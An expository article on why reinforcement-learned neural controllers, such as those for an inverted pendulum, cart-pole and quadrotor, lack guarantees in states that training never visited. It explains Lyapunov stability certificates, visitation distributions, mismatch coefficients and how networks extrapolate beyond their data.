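# What reinforcement-learned neural controllers do in states they never visited in training, and why this limits stability certificates

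## Background: learned controllers, regions of attraction and stability certificates

A controller is a rule that takes the current condition of a machine and returns what its motors should do next. Engineers can derive this rule from the machine's equations or have a computer find it through reinforcement learning. The rule is then usually a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers called weights, and the computer sets the weights by trial and error in simulation, guided by a numerical score. This often produces controllers that do well in tests but come with no proof that they always will.

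A stability certificate is a mathematical proof that a machine, under its controller, settles at a chosen goal from every starting condition in some region. However many test runs succeed, the next one may start from a condition that none of them covered. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives this as the reason safety-critical uses need formal proof as well as testing.

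### A pendulum held upright

Take a rod with a weight at its upper end, a hinge at its lower end and a motor at the hinge. Two numbers describe its state: the angle θ from upright and the angular velocity ω. The action is the torque u that the motor applies. The goal state is θ = 0, ω = 0, upright and still. In the version that Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, use, the angular acceleration is

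(m g l sin θ + u − 0.1 ω) / (m l²)

with a mass m of 0.15 kg, a length l of 0.5 m and gravity g of 9.81 m/s². The sine term is gravity, which pulls the weight further from upright as soon as it leaves it; the term in ω is friction. Their simulation moves in steps of 0.05 seconds. At each step the angle changes by 0.05 times the velocity, and the velocity by 0.05 times the acceleration. In general form, the next state is f(x, u), where x is the current state and u the action.

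The difficulty of the task depends on the torque limit. Gravity exerts a torque of at most mgl, here about 0.74 newton metres. Ledesma Martin and Pauli allow the motor 6 newton metres, roughly eight times as much, so it can lift the weight from any angle. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) sets a harder pendulum task, in which the motor is allowed only a third of mgl. Near upright, such a motor can hold the weight still only within about 19 degrees of vertical, where sin θ is at most one third. From rest at 30 degrees, the pendulum falls whatever the controller does, and it can come back up only by swinging to gather speed.

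A policy π maps the current state to an action. Here the policy is a neural network, and "policy" and "controller" mean the same thing. Yang and colleagues clip the network's output at the torque limits and shift it so that the torque at the goal keeps the system there. Once the policy is fixed, the next state is f(x, π(x)), so each state determines the one after it. The system together with its policy is the closed loop, and the sequence of states that follows from a starting state is a trajectory.

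### Training by reinforcement learning

*Pendulum*, a standard practice task in the Gymnasium software library, shows the usual set-up. Each episode, or run of the simulation, starts at a random angle anywhere on the circle, with a random velocity between −1 and 1 radians per second, and stops after 200 steps. The reward at each step is −(θ² + 0.1 ω² + 0.001 u²), where θ is the angle from upright, ω the angular velocity and u the torque. It ranges from about −16.3 to zero, which it reaches when the pendulum is upright and at rest with no torque. The return of an episode is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between zero and one. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead is multiplied by about 0.37. The learning algorithm runs many episodes and uses the recorded data in a gradient formula to shift the policy's weights towards a higher average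 return. During training the policy chooses its actions partly at random, to try alternatives. Afterwards users normally keep only its most likely action in each state, so Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, treat the finished policy as a fixed function.

A policy can achieve the highest possible return without making the closed loop stable. Long and colleagues reuse an example with a single number x as the state, where the next state is 2x + u and each step costs x² + u². Without control, the state doubles at every step. The policy with the lowest discounted cost can be calculated exactly, and it brings the state to zero only if the discount factor γ is above one third. At γ = 0.25, the state grows by about 22% at every step under the optimal policy, because discounting gives the later growth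 little weight. Training normally uses a discount factor close to one, so this particular failure seldom matters in practice, but a high return still doesn't guarantee stability.

### The region of attraction

The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the closed loop converges to the goal state. In his MIT course notes, *Underactuated Robotics*, Tedrake (2024) gives the simple example of a single number x whose rate of change is −x + x³. When x is between −1 and 1, the first term dominates and x moves back toward zero. Beyond 1 or −1, the cubic term dominates and x moves away from zero. The region of attraction of zero is therefore every x strictly between −1 and 1.

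The region of attraction depends on the policy as well as the machine, so a different policy on the same pendulum has a different region. With the weak motor, a policy that always pushes towards upright cannot recover the pendulum if it starts at rest more than 19 degrees from upright. A policy that has learned to swing the pendulum up may recover it from many of those positions.

For most nonlinear systems, nobody can write down an exact formula for the region of attraction. Each simulation tests only one starting state, and a box around the goal contains infinitely many, so simulation alone can't prove that the whole box lies inside the region.

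### Lyapunov's conditions

A way round this goes back to the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, in 1892. Tedrake introduces it with an ordinary pendulum that hangs down and swings with friction. Friction drains its energy and never adds any, so it must end at rest, and this conclusion needs no formula for the motion. A Lyapunov function V generalises the energy. It assigns a number to each state, and with the goal at x = 0 it satisfies three conditions on some set of states around the goal:

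- V(0) = 0;
- V(x) > 0 at every other state x;
- V(f(x, π(x))) < V(x) at every state x other than the goal.

The last condition, the decrease condition, is that V falls at every step of the closed loop. A sublevel set is the set of all states where V is no greater than some threshold c. If V and the closed loop are continuous, the sublevel set is closed and bounded, and all three conditions hold throughout it, then the whole set lies inside the region of attraction. Bof, Carli and Schenato (2018) prove the theorem in full in *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems*, and an outline of the proof follows.

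1. A trajectory that starts in the sublevel set cannot leave it. V is at most c at the start and smaller at the next state, so the next state is in the set too, and so on.
2. Along the trajectory V keeps falling and can never go below zero. It must therefore approach some value L, which is zero or more.
3. L cannot be positive. If it were, the trajectory would stay for ever among states where V is at least L, a closed and bounded set that does not contain the goal. The drop in V is positive everywhere on that set, and by continuity it has a smallest value d > 0. Losing at least d at every step, V would sooner or later fall below zero.
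4. So V goes to zero. The goal is the only state in the set where V is zero, and the state converges to it.

The smallest drop d exists only because the decrease condition holds at every state in the set. The condition fails if, for example, the policy's torque exactly cancels gravity at a lean of 10 degrees. A pendulum at rest there stays there, so its next state equals its current one and V does not decrease, whichever V is chosen.

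Tedrake's example, in discrete steps of 0.1, illustrates the conditions. The next state is x + 0.1(−x + x³), and V(x) = x² is a natural candidate. At x = 0.5, V falls from 0.25 to about 0.21. At x = 1.1, it rises from 1.21 to about 1.26. V decreases exactly when x is non-zero and strictly between −1 and 1, so every threshold below 1 meets the conditions. Together, these sublevel sets fill the whole region of attraction, which is unusual.

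### Region of interest, verifier and counterexample

Nobody does this algebra by hand for a neural policy. The engineer picks a region of interest, which is a bounded set of states, usually a box around the goal, and looks for a V that meets the conditions there. Ledesma Martin and Pauli begin with a box where the angle and the velocity both lie between −12 and 12.

A system that moves in steps can jump from inside the box to a state outside it, where no one has checked anything. Ledesma Martin and Pauli therefore draw a second, larger box that contains every state reachable in one step from the first. They find the smallest value c* that V takes in the frame between the two boxes, and keep only the states in the inner box where V is below a threshold smaller than c*. A trajectory from such a state cannot land in the frame, because V would have to rise to at least c* and V only falls. The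 states they keep form a certified region, which is a set proved to lie inside the region of attraction.

A program called a verifier tries to prove that a condition holds for every state in a set, typically by bounding the network's output over whole subsets of states at once. It may succeed, or it may return a counterexample, a state in the claimed region where a condition fails. It may also run out of time or end with bounds too loose to decide, which leaves the question open. The task is common enough that *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark for it, in which verifiers have to prove stability for a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, that moves in a vertical plane.

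Most certificates leave out a small region around the goal, because the decrease in V approaches zero there and proving that it stays positive becomes numerically very difficult. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong et al., 2025) chooses a small sublevel set as this region and proves that every trajectory from the large set enters it in finite time and stays there. This doesn't guarantee convergence to the goal, but staying close to it is enough for most practical purposes.

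A counterexample shows that a policy and one particular V don't satisfy Lyapunov's conditions together, but the policy may still be stable. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Hyperlyve*, a verifier for a common type of neural network, with a system whose trajectories do converge to the goal. Their candidate V, a network with eight neurons, divided the plane into sixteen pieces and violated the conditions in ten of them because it needed more training. When the pendulum rests at 10 degrees, however, the policy itself is at fault.

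### The true region and the certified one

A certified region contains only states with a proof of convergence, so it is never larger than the true region of attraction. It can be smaller, so a state outside it may still be safe.

Yang and colleagues give an example in which the gap between the certified region and the true one has nothing to do with the policy. The state is a point in the plane, and each step multiplies it by 0.9, so the point reaches the goal from anywhere and the true region is the whole plane. With a square from −1 to 1 as the region of interest and the squared distance from the goal as V, the older method certifies the largest circle that fits in the square, with an area of about 3.14. Their method also uses the fact that no step leads out of the square, so it certifies the whole square, with an area of 4. Both certified regions are far smaller than the true one because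 they are confined to the square.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli measured the same effect on their pendulum. With their best-performing type of V, the certified area averaged 132 over five training runs when they checked only the original box. They then enlarged the box ring by ring until the verifier failed, and the average rose to 821. They did not retrain the policies, so the true regions of attraction had not changed.

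Comparisons between methods need the same caution. For one pendulum task, Li and colleagues report an average certified volume of about 2,950 for their own method and about 71 for that of Yang and colleagues. Each method trained its own policy and its own V, so the more than fortyfold difference combines better control with better proof, and the two volumes alone cannot show how much each contributed.

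### An average on one side, every state on the other

Reinforcement learning scores a policy by its average return over episodes. Only states that occur in some episode affect that average, each weighted by how often and how early it occurs, and the policy itself strongly influences which states occur. *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee* (Han, Zhang et al., 2026) reports that mathematical results about learning from limited data typically bound the discounted sum of rewards and do not address the stability of the closed loop. The decrease condition, by contrast, must hold at every state in the set, regardless of how often or how early episodes reach it.

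Li and colleagues trained a controller together with a V for the cart-pole, a pole balanced on a moving cart. In one variant, they left out the final training stage, which searches for states that violate the decrease condition and trains on them. Every controller from this variant passed a test on trajectories simulated from random states in the claimed region, but none passed a deliberate search for violating states or formal verification. These failures do not prove that any of the controllers would drop the pole, since the fault may lie in V, but they do show that passing the trajectory test did not prove the claim for every state in the region.

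Training scores a reinforcement-learned policy only on the states its episodes visit. If no episode enters some part of the region of interest, the training return is the same whether the policy would act well or badly there. A stability certificate covers every state in the region, so its claim is false if the policy fails to stabilize the system from even one state in the unvisited part.

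## Which states training visits and which it leaves out

An exact formula gives the weight of each state in the average return. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) use it in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* to work out when training finds a good policy and when it stalls.

### How much each state counts

Fix a policy and a rule for choosing start states. Let P₀(x) be the probability that an episode starts in state x, P₁(x) the probability that it is in x one step later, and so on. The discounted visitation distribution is

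d(x) = (1 − γ) × [P₀(x) + γ P₁(x) + γ² P₂(x) + …]

The factor 1 − γ makes the values of d sum to one over all states. At γ = 0.99, the first state of an episode has a weight of 0.01, and the state 100 steps later has a weight of about 0.0037. A pendulum has a continuum of states, so the formula applies to small regions instead of single points.

Training changes the network's weights θ in the direction that raises the average return J fastest. For a policy that chooses its actions partly at random, the policy gradient theorem gives this direction:

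∇J(θ) = 1/(1 − γ) × Σₓ d(x) Σᵤ π(u|x) Q(x, u) ∇ log π(u|x)

Here π(u|x) is the probability that the policy picks action u in state x. Q(x, u) is the average discounted return after taking u in x and following the policy from then on. ∇ log π(u|x) is the direction in weight space that makes u more likely in x. The formula therefore gives more weight to actions that lead to high returns, and it multiplies each state's contribution by d(x). If d(x) is zero, the state adds nothing to the gradient, however bad the policy's action there may be.

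The simplest kind of policy is a table with separate numbers for each state, and training never changes the entries for states it doesn't visit. A neural network uses the same weights for all states, so updates for visited states also change its output in unvisited ones, but nothing in the update formula makes that change improve the action.

Many training programs don't follow the formula exactly. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm, runs the current policy, stores the steps and samples them uniformly, without the discount. A state at step 500 counts as much as the start state, although at γ = 0.99 the formula would give it less than 1% of that weight. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) proved in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* that, without the discount, policies stored as tables still reach the best possible return. They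 also proved that the gap between the two weightings shrinks at least as fast as 1 − γ as γ approaches 1. With neural networks on three small tasks, the undiscounted version sometimes learned faster when γ was small.

A state that episodes never reach has probability zero at every step, so its weight is zero with or without the discount. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that every state has a positive chance of being a start state.

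### Two policies with the same return

If two policies, π and π′, behave identically in every state that π visits, they earn the same average return.

1. Start both policies from the same start state. π visits this state, so both choose each action there with the same probability.
2. The next state therefore has the same probabilities under both policies, and it is again a state that π visits.
3. By repetition, every possible episode is equally likely under both policies. Its rewards are the same too, so the averages agree.

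The training objective therefore gives no reason to prefer π to π′, whatever π′ does in the states that π never visits.

*Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control* (Razin, Alexander et al., 2024) studies a setting where the training cost does not determine what a controller does in unvisited states. In a small case of this setting, the state is a point in the plane, the action is a push that the system adds to the state, and the cost at each step is the squared distance from the goal at (0, 0). Every training episode starts at (1, 0). The best controller pushes by (−1, 0) there, reaches the goal in one step and stays. A linear controller can combine this push with any response at (0, 1). From (0, 1), one such controller moves the state straight to the goal, another leaves it in place, and a third doubles its distance from the goal at every step. All three have the same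 training cost, but only the first is stable on a square around the goal.

States that episodes visit almost never are nearly as invisible. Agarwal and colleagues use an identity, the performance difference lemma, that expresses the gap between two policies' returns as an average over d, the visitation distribution of π:

J(π) − J(π′) = 1/(1 − γ) × Σₓ d(x) Σᵤ π(u|x) A′(x, u)

The advantage A′(x, u) is the amount by which the return of π′ from x would change if its first action were u instead of its usual choice. Wherever the two policies agree, the inner sum is zero, because the advantages of a policy's own actions average to zero. This proves the equal-return result a second time and also bounds the difference in return when the policies disagree only in rarely visited states. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, no return or advantage exceeds 100. If π′ differs from π only in a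 region that carries one millionth of the total weight, the two returns differ by at most 0.01, even if π′ drops the machine every time it enters that region.

Even perfect training would not remove the problem. *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves that a policy has the best average return exactly when it does as well as possible from the start states, ignoring start states of probability zero. The engineer's choice of start states therefore determines which states this guarantee covers.

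### Where episodes start and stop

The Gymnasium library's documentation gives the rules for its standard tasks, which include *Pendulum* and two tasks in which the controller balances a pole on a moving cart, *Cart Pole* and *Inverted Pendulum*.

| Task | Start states | Episode stops early if | Step limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | any angle, velocity within ±1 | never | 200 |
| Cart Pole | all four state numbers within ±0.05 | pole passes 12° or cart passes 2.4 from the centre | 500 |
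| Inverted Pendulum | random perturbation of scale 0.01 | pole passes 0.2 radians, about 11.5° | 1,000 |

*Pendulum* has the broadest start rule. According to Gymnasium, though, its speeds range up to 8 radians per second in either direction, so the start velocities cover only an eighth of the range. The pendulum has to swing into the remaining states, and gravity limits which combinations of angle and speed occur. A uniform rod one metre long that falls from upright without friction passes the bottom at about 7.7 radians per second, and gravity slows it again on the way up. Fast states therefore cluster near the bottom of the swing. Passing upright at 5 radians per second is much rarer, because the motor has to keep driving the pendulum during the upswing, and the reward favours stopping at the top. A box that covers all angles and speeds contains both the common and the rare states.

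In *Cart Pole*, the stopping rule keeps the policy from acting at large pole angles during training. The pole starts within about 3 degrees of upright, and the episode ends once it passes 12 degrees, before the policy acts again. The simulator can report angles up to 24 degrees, but the training data never include an action taken at 15. A stability certificate for a region that includes 15 degrees would therefore cover states in which the policy never acted during training.

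In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) measured the effect of narrow starts on simulated walking machines, whose default tasks start each joint within 0.1 radians of a fixed pose. They trained some policies from these narrow starts and others from joint angles spread over a set fraction of each joint's range, with ten runs per setting, and tested both from the wide starts. On Walker2D, a two-legged figure, with starts spread over half of each joint's range, the narrowly trained policies scored 199 on average and the widely trained ones 1,793.

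On HalfCheetah, a running figure, starting training episodes from the full range of states made no such difference. Policies trained from narrow starts scored 2,118, and those trained from the full range scored 2,002. Reda and colleagues think this is because the figure is naturally stable, so it soon settles into similar states wherever it starts. If they are right, narrow starts do little harm when the machine's own motion brings it back to familiar states. An inverted pendulum moves away from upright when left alone, so its own motion can't be relied on to do this.

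Engineers often tighten step limits and stopping rules deliberately. A humanoid robot that falls early in training may spend the rest of the episode struggling on the ground, and these samples then dominate the data. Ending the episode at the fall saves that simulation time for useful states. *Learning natural locomotion behaviors for humanoid robots using human knowledge* (2020) describes this problem with falls and a related one, that samples cluster around a single pose when every episode starts in it.

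Ending episodes early can make learning much easier. In *DeepMimic* (2018), where simulated characters learn to imitate recorded movements, some characters trained without early stopping fell over and mimed the movement lying on the ground. In *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021), two algorithms learned to walk or hop only with simple limits such as a minimum body height. The limits worked because they greatly reduced the states that training had to deal with. *Self-Imitation Learning of Locomotion Movements through Termination Curriculum* (2019) ends an episode as soon as the reward at a single step falls below a threshold, which keeps the data close to the ideal movement. These rules make learning easier by removing the states from which the machine would have to recover, and a region of attraction consists largely of such states.

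### Exploration, improvement and stored data

The states visited in an episode depend partly on the system's own dynamics. Razin and colleagues compare two linear systems that each start from a single state. In one, the state stays on its original line through the goal, so training never covers any other direction. In the other, each step moves the state from one axis to the next, so a single start state leads to all of them. Their simulated pendulum and quadcopter lie somewhere in between. An untrained network's outputs are usually near zero, so both machines fall at first and early episodes include states lower than the start.

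Random actions add more states, but the number depends on how the program generates the actions. *Exploration Behavior of Untrained Policies* (2025) shows in a toy model that one fixed random network drives the system along a fairly straight path, because its outputs vary smoothly from state to state. Drawing a new random network at every step produces a wandering path.

Random actions alone seldom take an episode far through states with higher penalties. *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* describes a row of states where every episode starts at the left end. The penalty per step is 1 at the left end, 2 in the middle and 0 at the right end, so over a long run the best policy always moves right. A policy that always moves left never leaves the first state and so never visits the others. From the first state, a single step to the right looks worse than staying. No small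 change to this policy improves it, so training stops there.

Agarwal and colleagues show that giving every action some probability is not enough either. In their example, the states form a row with the only reward at the far end, and the policy moves towards it with probability less than a quarter in each state. With 1,000 states in between, the gradient is smaller than 10⁻¹¹⁹, even though the return is at least 125 below the best possible. Training therefore has no usable signal, even with exact arithmetic and no sampling error.

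Training can also reward the policy for visiting new states. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (2026) makes coverage itself the goal, but the result still depends on the settings. In a simulated set of five rooms, a discount factor of 0.9 worked well with little data, while 0.99 eventually covered more states. Values of 0.8 or less, and 0.999, slowed the search or left more states unvisited.

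As the policy improves, it visits a narrower range of states again. If a trained policy brings the pendulum upright within 40 steps of a 200-step episode and holds it there, at least 80% of the data comes from a pendulum standing almost still. Much of this data may lie in the small region around the goal that most certificates leave out.

Reda and colleagues found indirect evidence that training narrows the range of states a policy visits. They removed the last layer of a fully trained network and used the rest to process the state in a new training run on the same task. The new run learned as fast as usual at first but levelled off at a lower return. They attributed this to the trained policy having steered towards one part of the state space, which left its network with a poor representation of the more exploratory states.

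Some algorithms counteract this with a replay buffer, which stores steps from earlier versions of the policy. An older, less skilled version may have visited many states that the current one avoids, and its data continue to influence training until newer steps replace them. *Global Optimality and Finite Sample Analysis of Softmax Off-Policy Actor Critic* (2021) proves that learning from another policy's data can reach the best return without any assumption about the start states, provided that the policy collecting the data explores sufficiently.

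A replay buffer keeps states that training has already visited, but it cannot add new ones. Reda and colleagues trained their walkers with TD3, which learns from such a buffer, and the policies trained from a narrow range of starting states still failed when started from a wider range.

### The distribution mismatch coefficient

Theorists measure poor coverage with the distribution mismatch coefficient D, the largest value of d*(x)/μ(x) over all states x. Here μ is the distribution of start states in training, and d* is the visitation distribution of an optimal policy from the start states on which users will judge the result. If d* puts 10% of its weight on a state where only 0.1% of training episodes start, D is at least 100.

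Xiao (2022), in *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods*, states that D is finite if μ, the distribution of training start states, gives positive probability to every state that the optimal policy visits, and infinite otherwise. When training starts uniformly across all n states, D is at most n.

The coefficient appears in guarantees about the speed of training. For a basic form of policy gradient, with n states, m possible actions and rewards between 0 and 1, Agarwal and colleagues prove that training comes within ε of the best return after about

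64 γ n m D² / ((1 − γ)⁶ ε²)

updates. With an infinite D the formula gives no finite number, so the guarantee is empty. An empty guarantee is no evidence of failure, since the formula gives a number of updates that is enough and says nothing about how many are necessary. *Cart Pole* shows the difference. A single push takes the cart's velocity outside the start range of ±0.05, so on any grid fine enough to separate the start states from their surroundings, the coefficient is infinite. Reinforcement learning solves the task routinely all the same.

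The formula is also very pessimistic when coverage is perfect. With 100 states, three actions, γ = 0.99 and a maximum return of 100, it requires about 2 × 10¹⁶ updates to get within 1 of the best return, even at D = 1, the smallest possible value. For a related algorithm, natural policy gradient, Agarwal and colleagues prove a bound of 2/((1 − γ)² ε), which has no mismatch coefficient and comes to 20,000 updates here. This bound assumes exact gradients and a table instead of a network. It guarantees a good return, but it guarantees nothing about states that episodes cannot reach from the start states.

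Other results require training to cover every state. The convergence theorem in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) holds only if training has a positive probability of starting in each state.

A small coefficient also doesn't prove that training covered the states a certificate needs, because it compares training only with the states that an optimal policy visits, and a certificate concerns every state in a region. Xiao points out that D equals 1 when training starts from the states in which the optimal policy settles in the long run. For a policy that stabilises a pendulum, the only such state is the goal, upright and at rest. If every episode began there, D would have its ideal value, but the controller would learn nothing about recovering from a fall.

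### The cost of visiting everything

Starting episodes everywhere is impractical because the number of states grows too quickly with the number of quantities that describe the machine. Dividing the range of each quantity into ten parts gives 100 cells for a pendulum, which has two quantities, angle and velocity. A cart-pole has four quantities and therefore 10⁴ cells. A quadrotor that moves in three dimensions has twelve (three position coordinates, three tilt angles and the velocities of all six) and therefore 10¹² cells. At a million simulated steps per second, visiting each of the quadrotor's cells once would take more than eleven days, even if the program never entered the same cell twice.

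Dividing each quantity into ten parts is also too coarse. Each pendulum cell would be 36 degrees wide, but the weak motor in the task of Yang and colleagues can hold the weight still only within about 19 degrees of upright. One cell could contain both states where the motor can hold the weight and states from which the pendulum must fall. With 100 parts per quantity, the pendulum has 10⁴ cells, which are still easy to cover. The quadrotor has 10²⁴, which would take the same program about 30 billion years.

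Training therefore leaves most cells of a larger machine's state space empty and relies on the network to act sensibly between the visited states. Crandall, Yates and Wilhelmi, in *Lyapunov Guarantees for Learned Policies*, note that people generally trust a learned policy in areas that the data represent well. They call it "a major open question" what counts as well represented and how far beyond the sampled states the policy remains valid.

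## What the network does where it had no data

A trained policy returns an action for every state, including states that no training episode reached. The actions in these unvisited states are arbitrary only in the sense that the training objective did not select them. They are not random, because the finished network is a fixed formula that always gives the same action for the same state. They depend on the network's architecture, its random initial weights, and the changes that training made to those weights to improve the actions in visited states.

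Mustakim and Lehnert (2026), in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, use the word more strictly. They assume that the policy is nearly optimal in the states that training visited, and they assume nothing at all about it elsewhere. The policy's return then falls short of the best possible return by at most

1/(1 − γ) × [p ε (R + γV/2) + q V]

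Here p and q are the shares of the visitation distribution that fall on visited and unvisited states. ε measures how far the policy's action probabilities are from the best ones in visited states, R is the largest reward, and V = R/(1 − γ) is the largest return. If γ = 0.99, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the policy is perfect in visited states (ε = 0), the bound is 10,000 × q, which is small if the policy almost never enters unvisited states. But if a run starts in an unvisited state, that state alone contributes 0.01 to q, and the bound rises to at least 100, the whole range of possible returns. A certificate has to cover such starts, so a bound of this kind cannot support one.

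Real networks have less freedom than this worst case allows, because their outputs vary continuously and they use the same weights for visited and unvisited states. The remaining freedom can still make a large difference, even in a system with a single state variable.

### Four policies with the same training return

Suppose the next state is 1.1x + 0.1u, where x is the current state and the action u can be anything between −3 and 3. Without control, the state grows by 10% at every step. Every training episode starts with x between −1 and 1, and the policy learns u = −2x there. The next state is then 0.9x, so episodes never leave that interval and training provides no data from outside it.

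At x = 1 the policy outputs −2. Suppose that for x > 1 the network's output is a straight line with slope s, u = −2 + s(x − 1), clipped to between −3 and 3, and that its output below x = −1 is the mirror image. Four values of s give four policies.

| Slope s beyond x = 1 | Action at x = 2 | Start states that converge to zero |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −3 (the limit) | between −3 and 3 |
| 0 | −2 | between −2 and 2 |
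| 1 | −1 | between −1.5 and 1.5 |
| 4 | +2 | between −1.2 and 1.2 |

The last column comes from comparing the policy's output u with −x. A positive state shrinks when 1.1x + 0.1u is less than x, which happens when u is less than −x. The policy therefore recovers a start state above 1 if its output stays below −x from 1 up to that state. For slopes s of 0, 1 and 4, the output equals −x at x = (2 + s)/(1 + s), and from any larger x the state grows without limit. With a slope of −2, the output reaches its limit of −3 at x = 1.5 and stays there, so it equals −x at x = 3. No policy can recover from a larger x, because at x = 3 the strongest possible push only holds the state still.

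From x = 1.3, the policy with slope 4 takes the state to 1.35 and then to 1.425. The policy with slope 0 takes it to 1.23, then to 1.153, and eventually to zero. All four policies earn the same return in training because they act identically in every state that episodes visit. A certificate for the interval from −1.4 to 1.4 would be true of every policy except the one with slope 4.

A steeper upward slope brings the boundary closer to 1, and a steep enough one brings it arbitrarily close. Every slope of −0.5 or lower gives the full interval up to 3, so many different continuations are equally good here, provided that the output stays below −x.

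### Where the slope comes from

A common type of network consists of ReLU neurons. Each one computes a weighted sum z of its inputs plus a constant and outputs max(0, z), so it is silent below some threshold and rises in a straight line above it. Before the cut-off, all four policies are small ReLU networks:

u = −2x + (s + 2) max(0, x − 1) − (s + 2) max(0, −x − 1)

The last two neurons output zero whenever x is between −1 and 1. They don't affect any action in training, so the gradient for their weights is zero and training doesn't change them. If the network starts with two such neurons, s + 2 keeps its random initial value. If it starts with none, only the part −2x, which was trained on visited states, extends beyond 1. Its slope of −2 is the best of the four. Larger networks usually contain both kinds of neuron, and their contributions add up. Some training programs also shrink every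 weight slightly at each update, which would gradually pull s + 2 towards zero without any data from outside the interval.

Razin and colleagues prove a similar result for linear controllers. In their setting, the policy gradient is always a combination of states visited in training, so training never changes the controller's response to any state orthogonal to all of them. They start from zero weights, so that response stays zero. In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, policy gradient from zero weights finds the controller that does nothing at (0, 1) and leaves the state where it is.

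The result is quite different when the system's own motion leads through all directions. In the system in which each step moves the state from one axis to the next, Razin and colleagues compare the trained controller with the one that does nothing in unseen directions. They measure the error as the squared size of the state one step after an unseen start. The trained controller's error is at most

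4(D − 1)² / (H + D)²

of the other controller's, where D is the number of state quantities and H the length of an episode. With five quantities and 20 steps, that is about 10%. With 100 steps it is about 0.6%. Longer episodes help because they pass through each direction more often.

This second result also shows that policy gradient does not always find the solution with the smallest weights, as gradient descent is known to do when it fits a linear formula to data that many formulas match equally well. Among controllers with the lowest training cost, the one with the smallest weights does nothing in unseen directions, and policy gradient does not find it in the axis-to-axis system. For linear systems with randomly chosen dynamics, Razin and colleagues prove only a small improvement over doing nothing, and only for the first training update.

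### ReLU networks along a ray

A ReLU network divides its input space into a finite number of pieces and is linear on each of them. Any ray from the origin eventually enters a piece that it never leaves, and from there on the output is exactly linear along the ray. This is true of every ReLU network, however it was trained, but we can't tell from this alone how far out the linear part begins.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that in one setting it begins early. Let f be the network's output, v a direction and t the distance from the origin along v. The slope of the output over a further stretch h,

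[f((t + h)v) − f(tv)] / h,

approaches a constant β, which depends on the direction and on the training data. To bring the slope within ε of β, a distance of order 1/ε is enough, so a tenfold greater distance gives a tenfold tighter guarantee. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer that learn given target values by minimising the squared error. It also assumes the neural tangent kernel regime, in which the layer is infinitely wide, the random initial weights have a particular scale, and gradient descent takes infinitely small steps.

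Finite networks behaved the same way in experiments. Xu and colleagues fitted straight lines to the outputs of networks with various depths, widths and training settings, along directions outside the data. Every fit had an R² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit, and the outputs became linear almost immediately beyond the edge of the data.

Reinforcement learning violates several of the theorem's assumptions because its networks are finite, no one supplies target actions, and the data change as the policy improves. The 1/t rate is therefore only a guide for learned policies, but the output of any ReLU policy eventually becomes a straight line along each ray from the origin. In most control tasks the origin is the goal state, so these rays lead away from the goal.

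With an action limit, the policy for a machine with one motor settles to one constant action in each direction far from the goal. Yang and colleagues use leaky ReLU neurons, which keep a small slope below their threshold, and cut the output off at the torque limits. If β is positive along a ray, the motor ends up pushing at its upper limit. If β is negative, it ends up at its lower limit, and if β is zero, the push settles at a constant value in between. In the one-dimensional example, the policy with slope 4 reaches +3 at x = 2.25, which is the worst action available there. The limit keeps the output physically possible, but it doesn't correct the direction of the push.

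Linear extrapolation is sometimes correct. Xu and colleagues prove that, given enough data, a network recovers a linear target everywhere if the training data surround the origin in all directions. In their experiments, the error was much larger when one input had stayed constant in the data or had taken only positive values. A balancing task with nearly linear dynamics and a strong motor is therefore a favourable case. A pendulum with a motor far stronger than gravity can return to upright from any angle with a torque proportional to the lean, so extending the near-upright policy in a straight line makes sense.

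The same linear extrapolation fails with the weak motor, which can produce only a third of the largest gravity torque. A policy normally holds the pendulum upright by pushing against its motion, but to swing it up from below, the policy has to push with the motion to add energy. A policy that learned only near upright and extrapolates linearly keeps opposing the motion, which removes the energy needed for the swing.

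The designer's choice of inputs also determines which states count as outside the training data. Gymnasium's *Pendulum* gives the network the angular velocity and the sine and cosine of the angle, which always lie between −1 and 1. An angle of 370 degrees has the same sine and cosine as 10 degrees, so only the velocity can fall outside the range seen in training.

### Smooth activations

Many recent networks use smoother neurons. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, point out that the theorem about straight lines applies to ReLU and does not automatically extend to other types. They trained three networks, each with one hidden layer of 64 neurons, to reproduce x² for x between −3 and 3, and then evaluated them between −6 and 6. All three fitted the training range almost exactly but departed from the curve immediately outside it.

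The ReLU network continued at a slope of roughly 6, the slope of the curve at x = 3. A line with that slope reaches about 27 at x = 6, where the correct value is 36. The second network used sigmoid neurons, which flatten out for large positive and negative inputs, so its output levelled off at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other, well above the value of 9 at the edge of the data.

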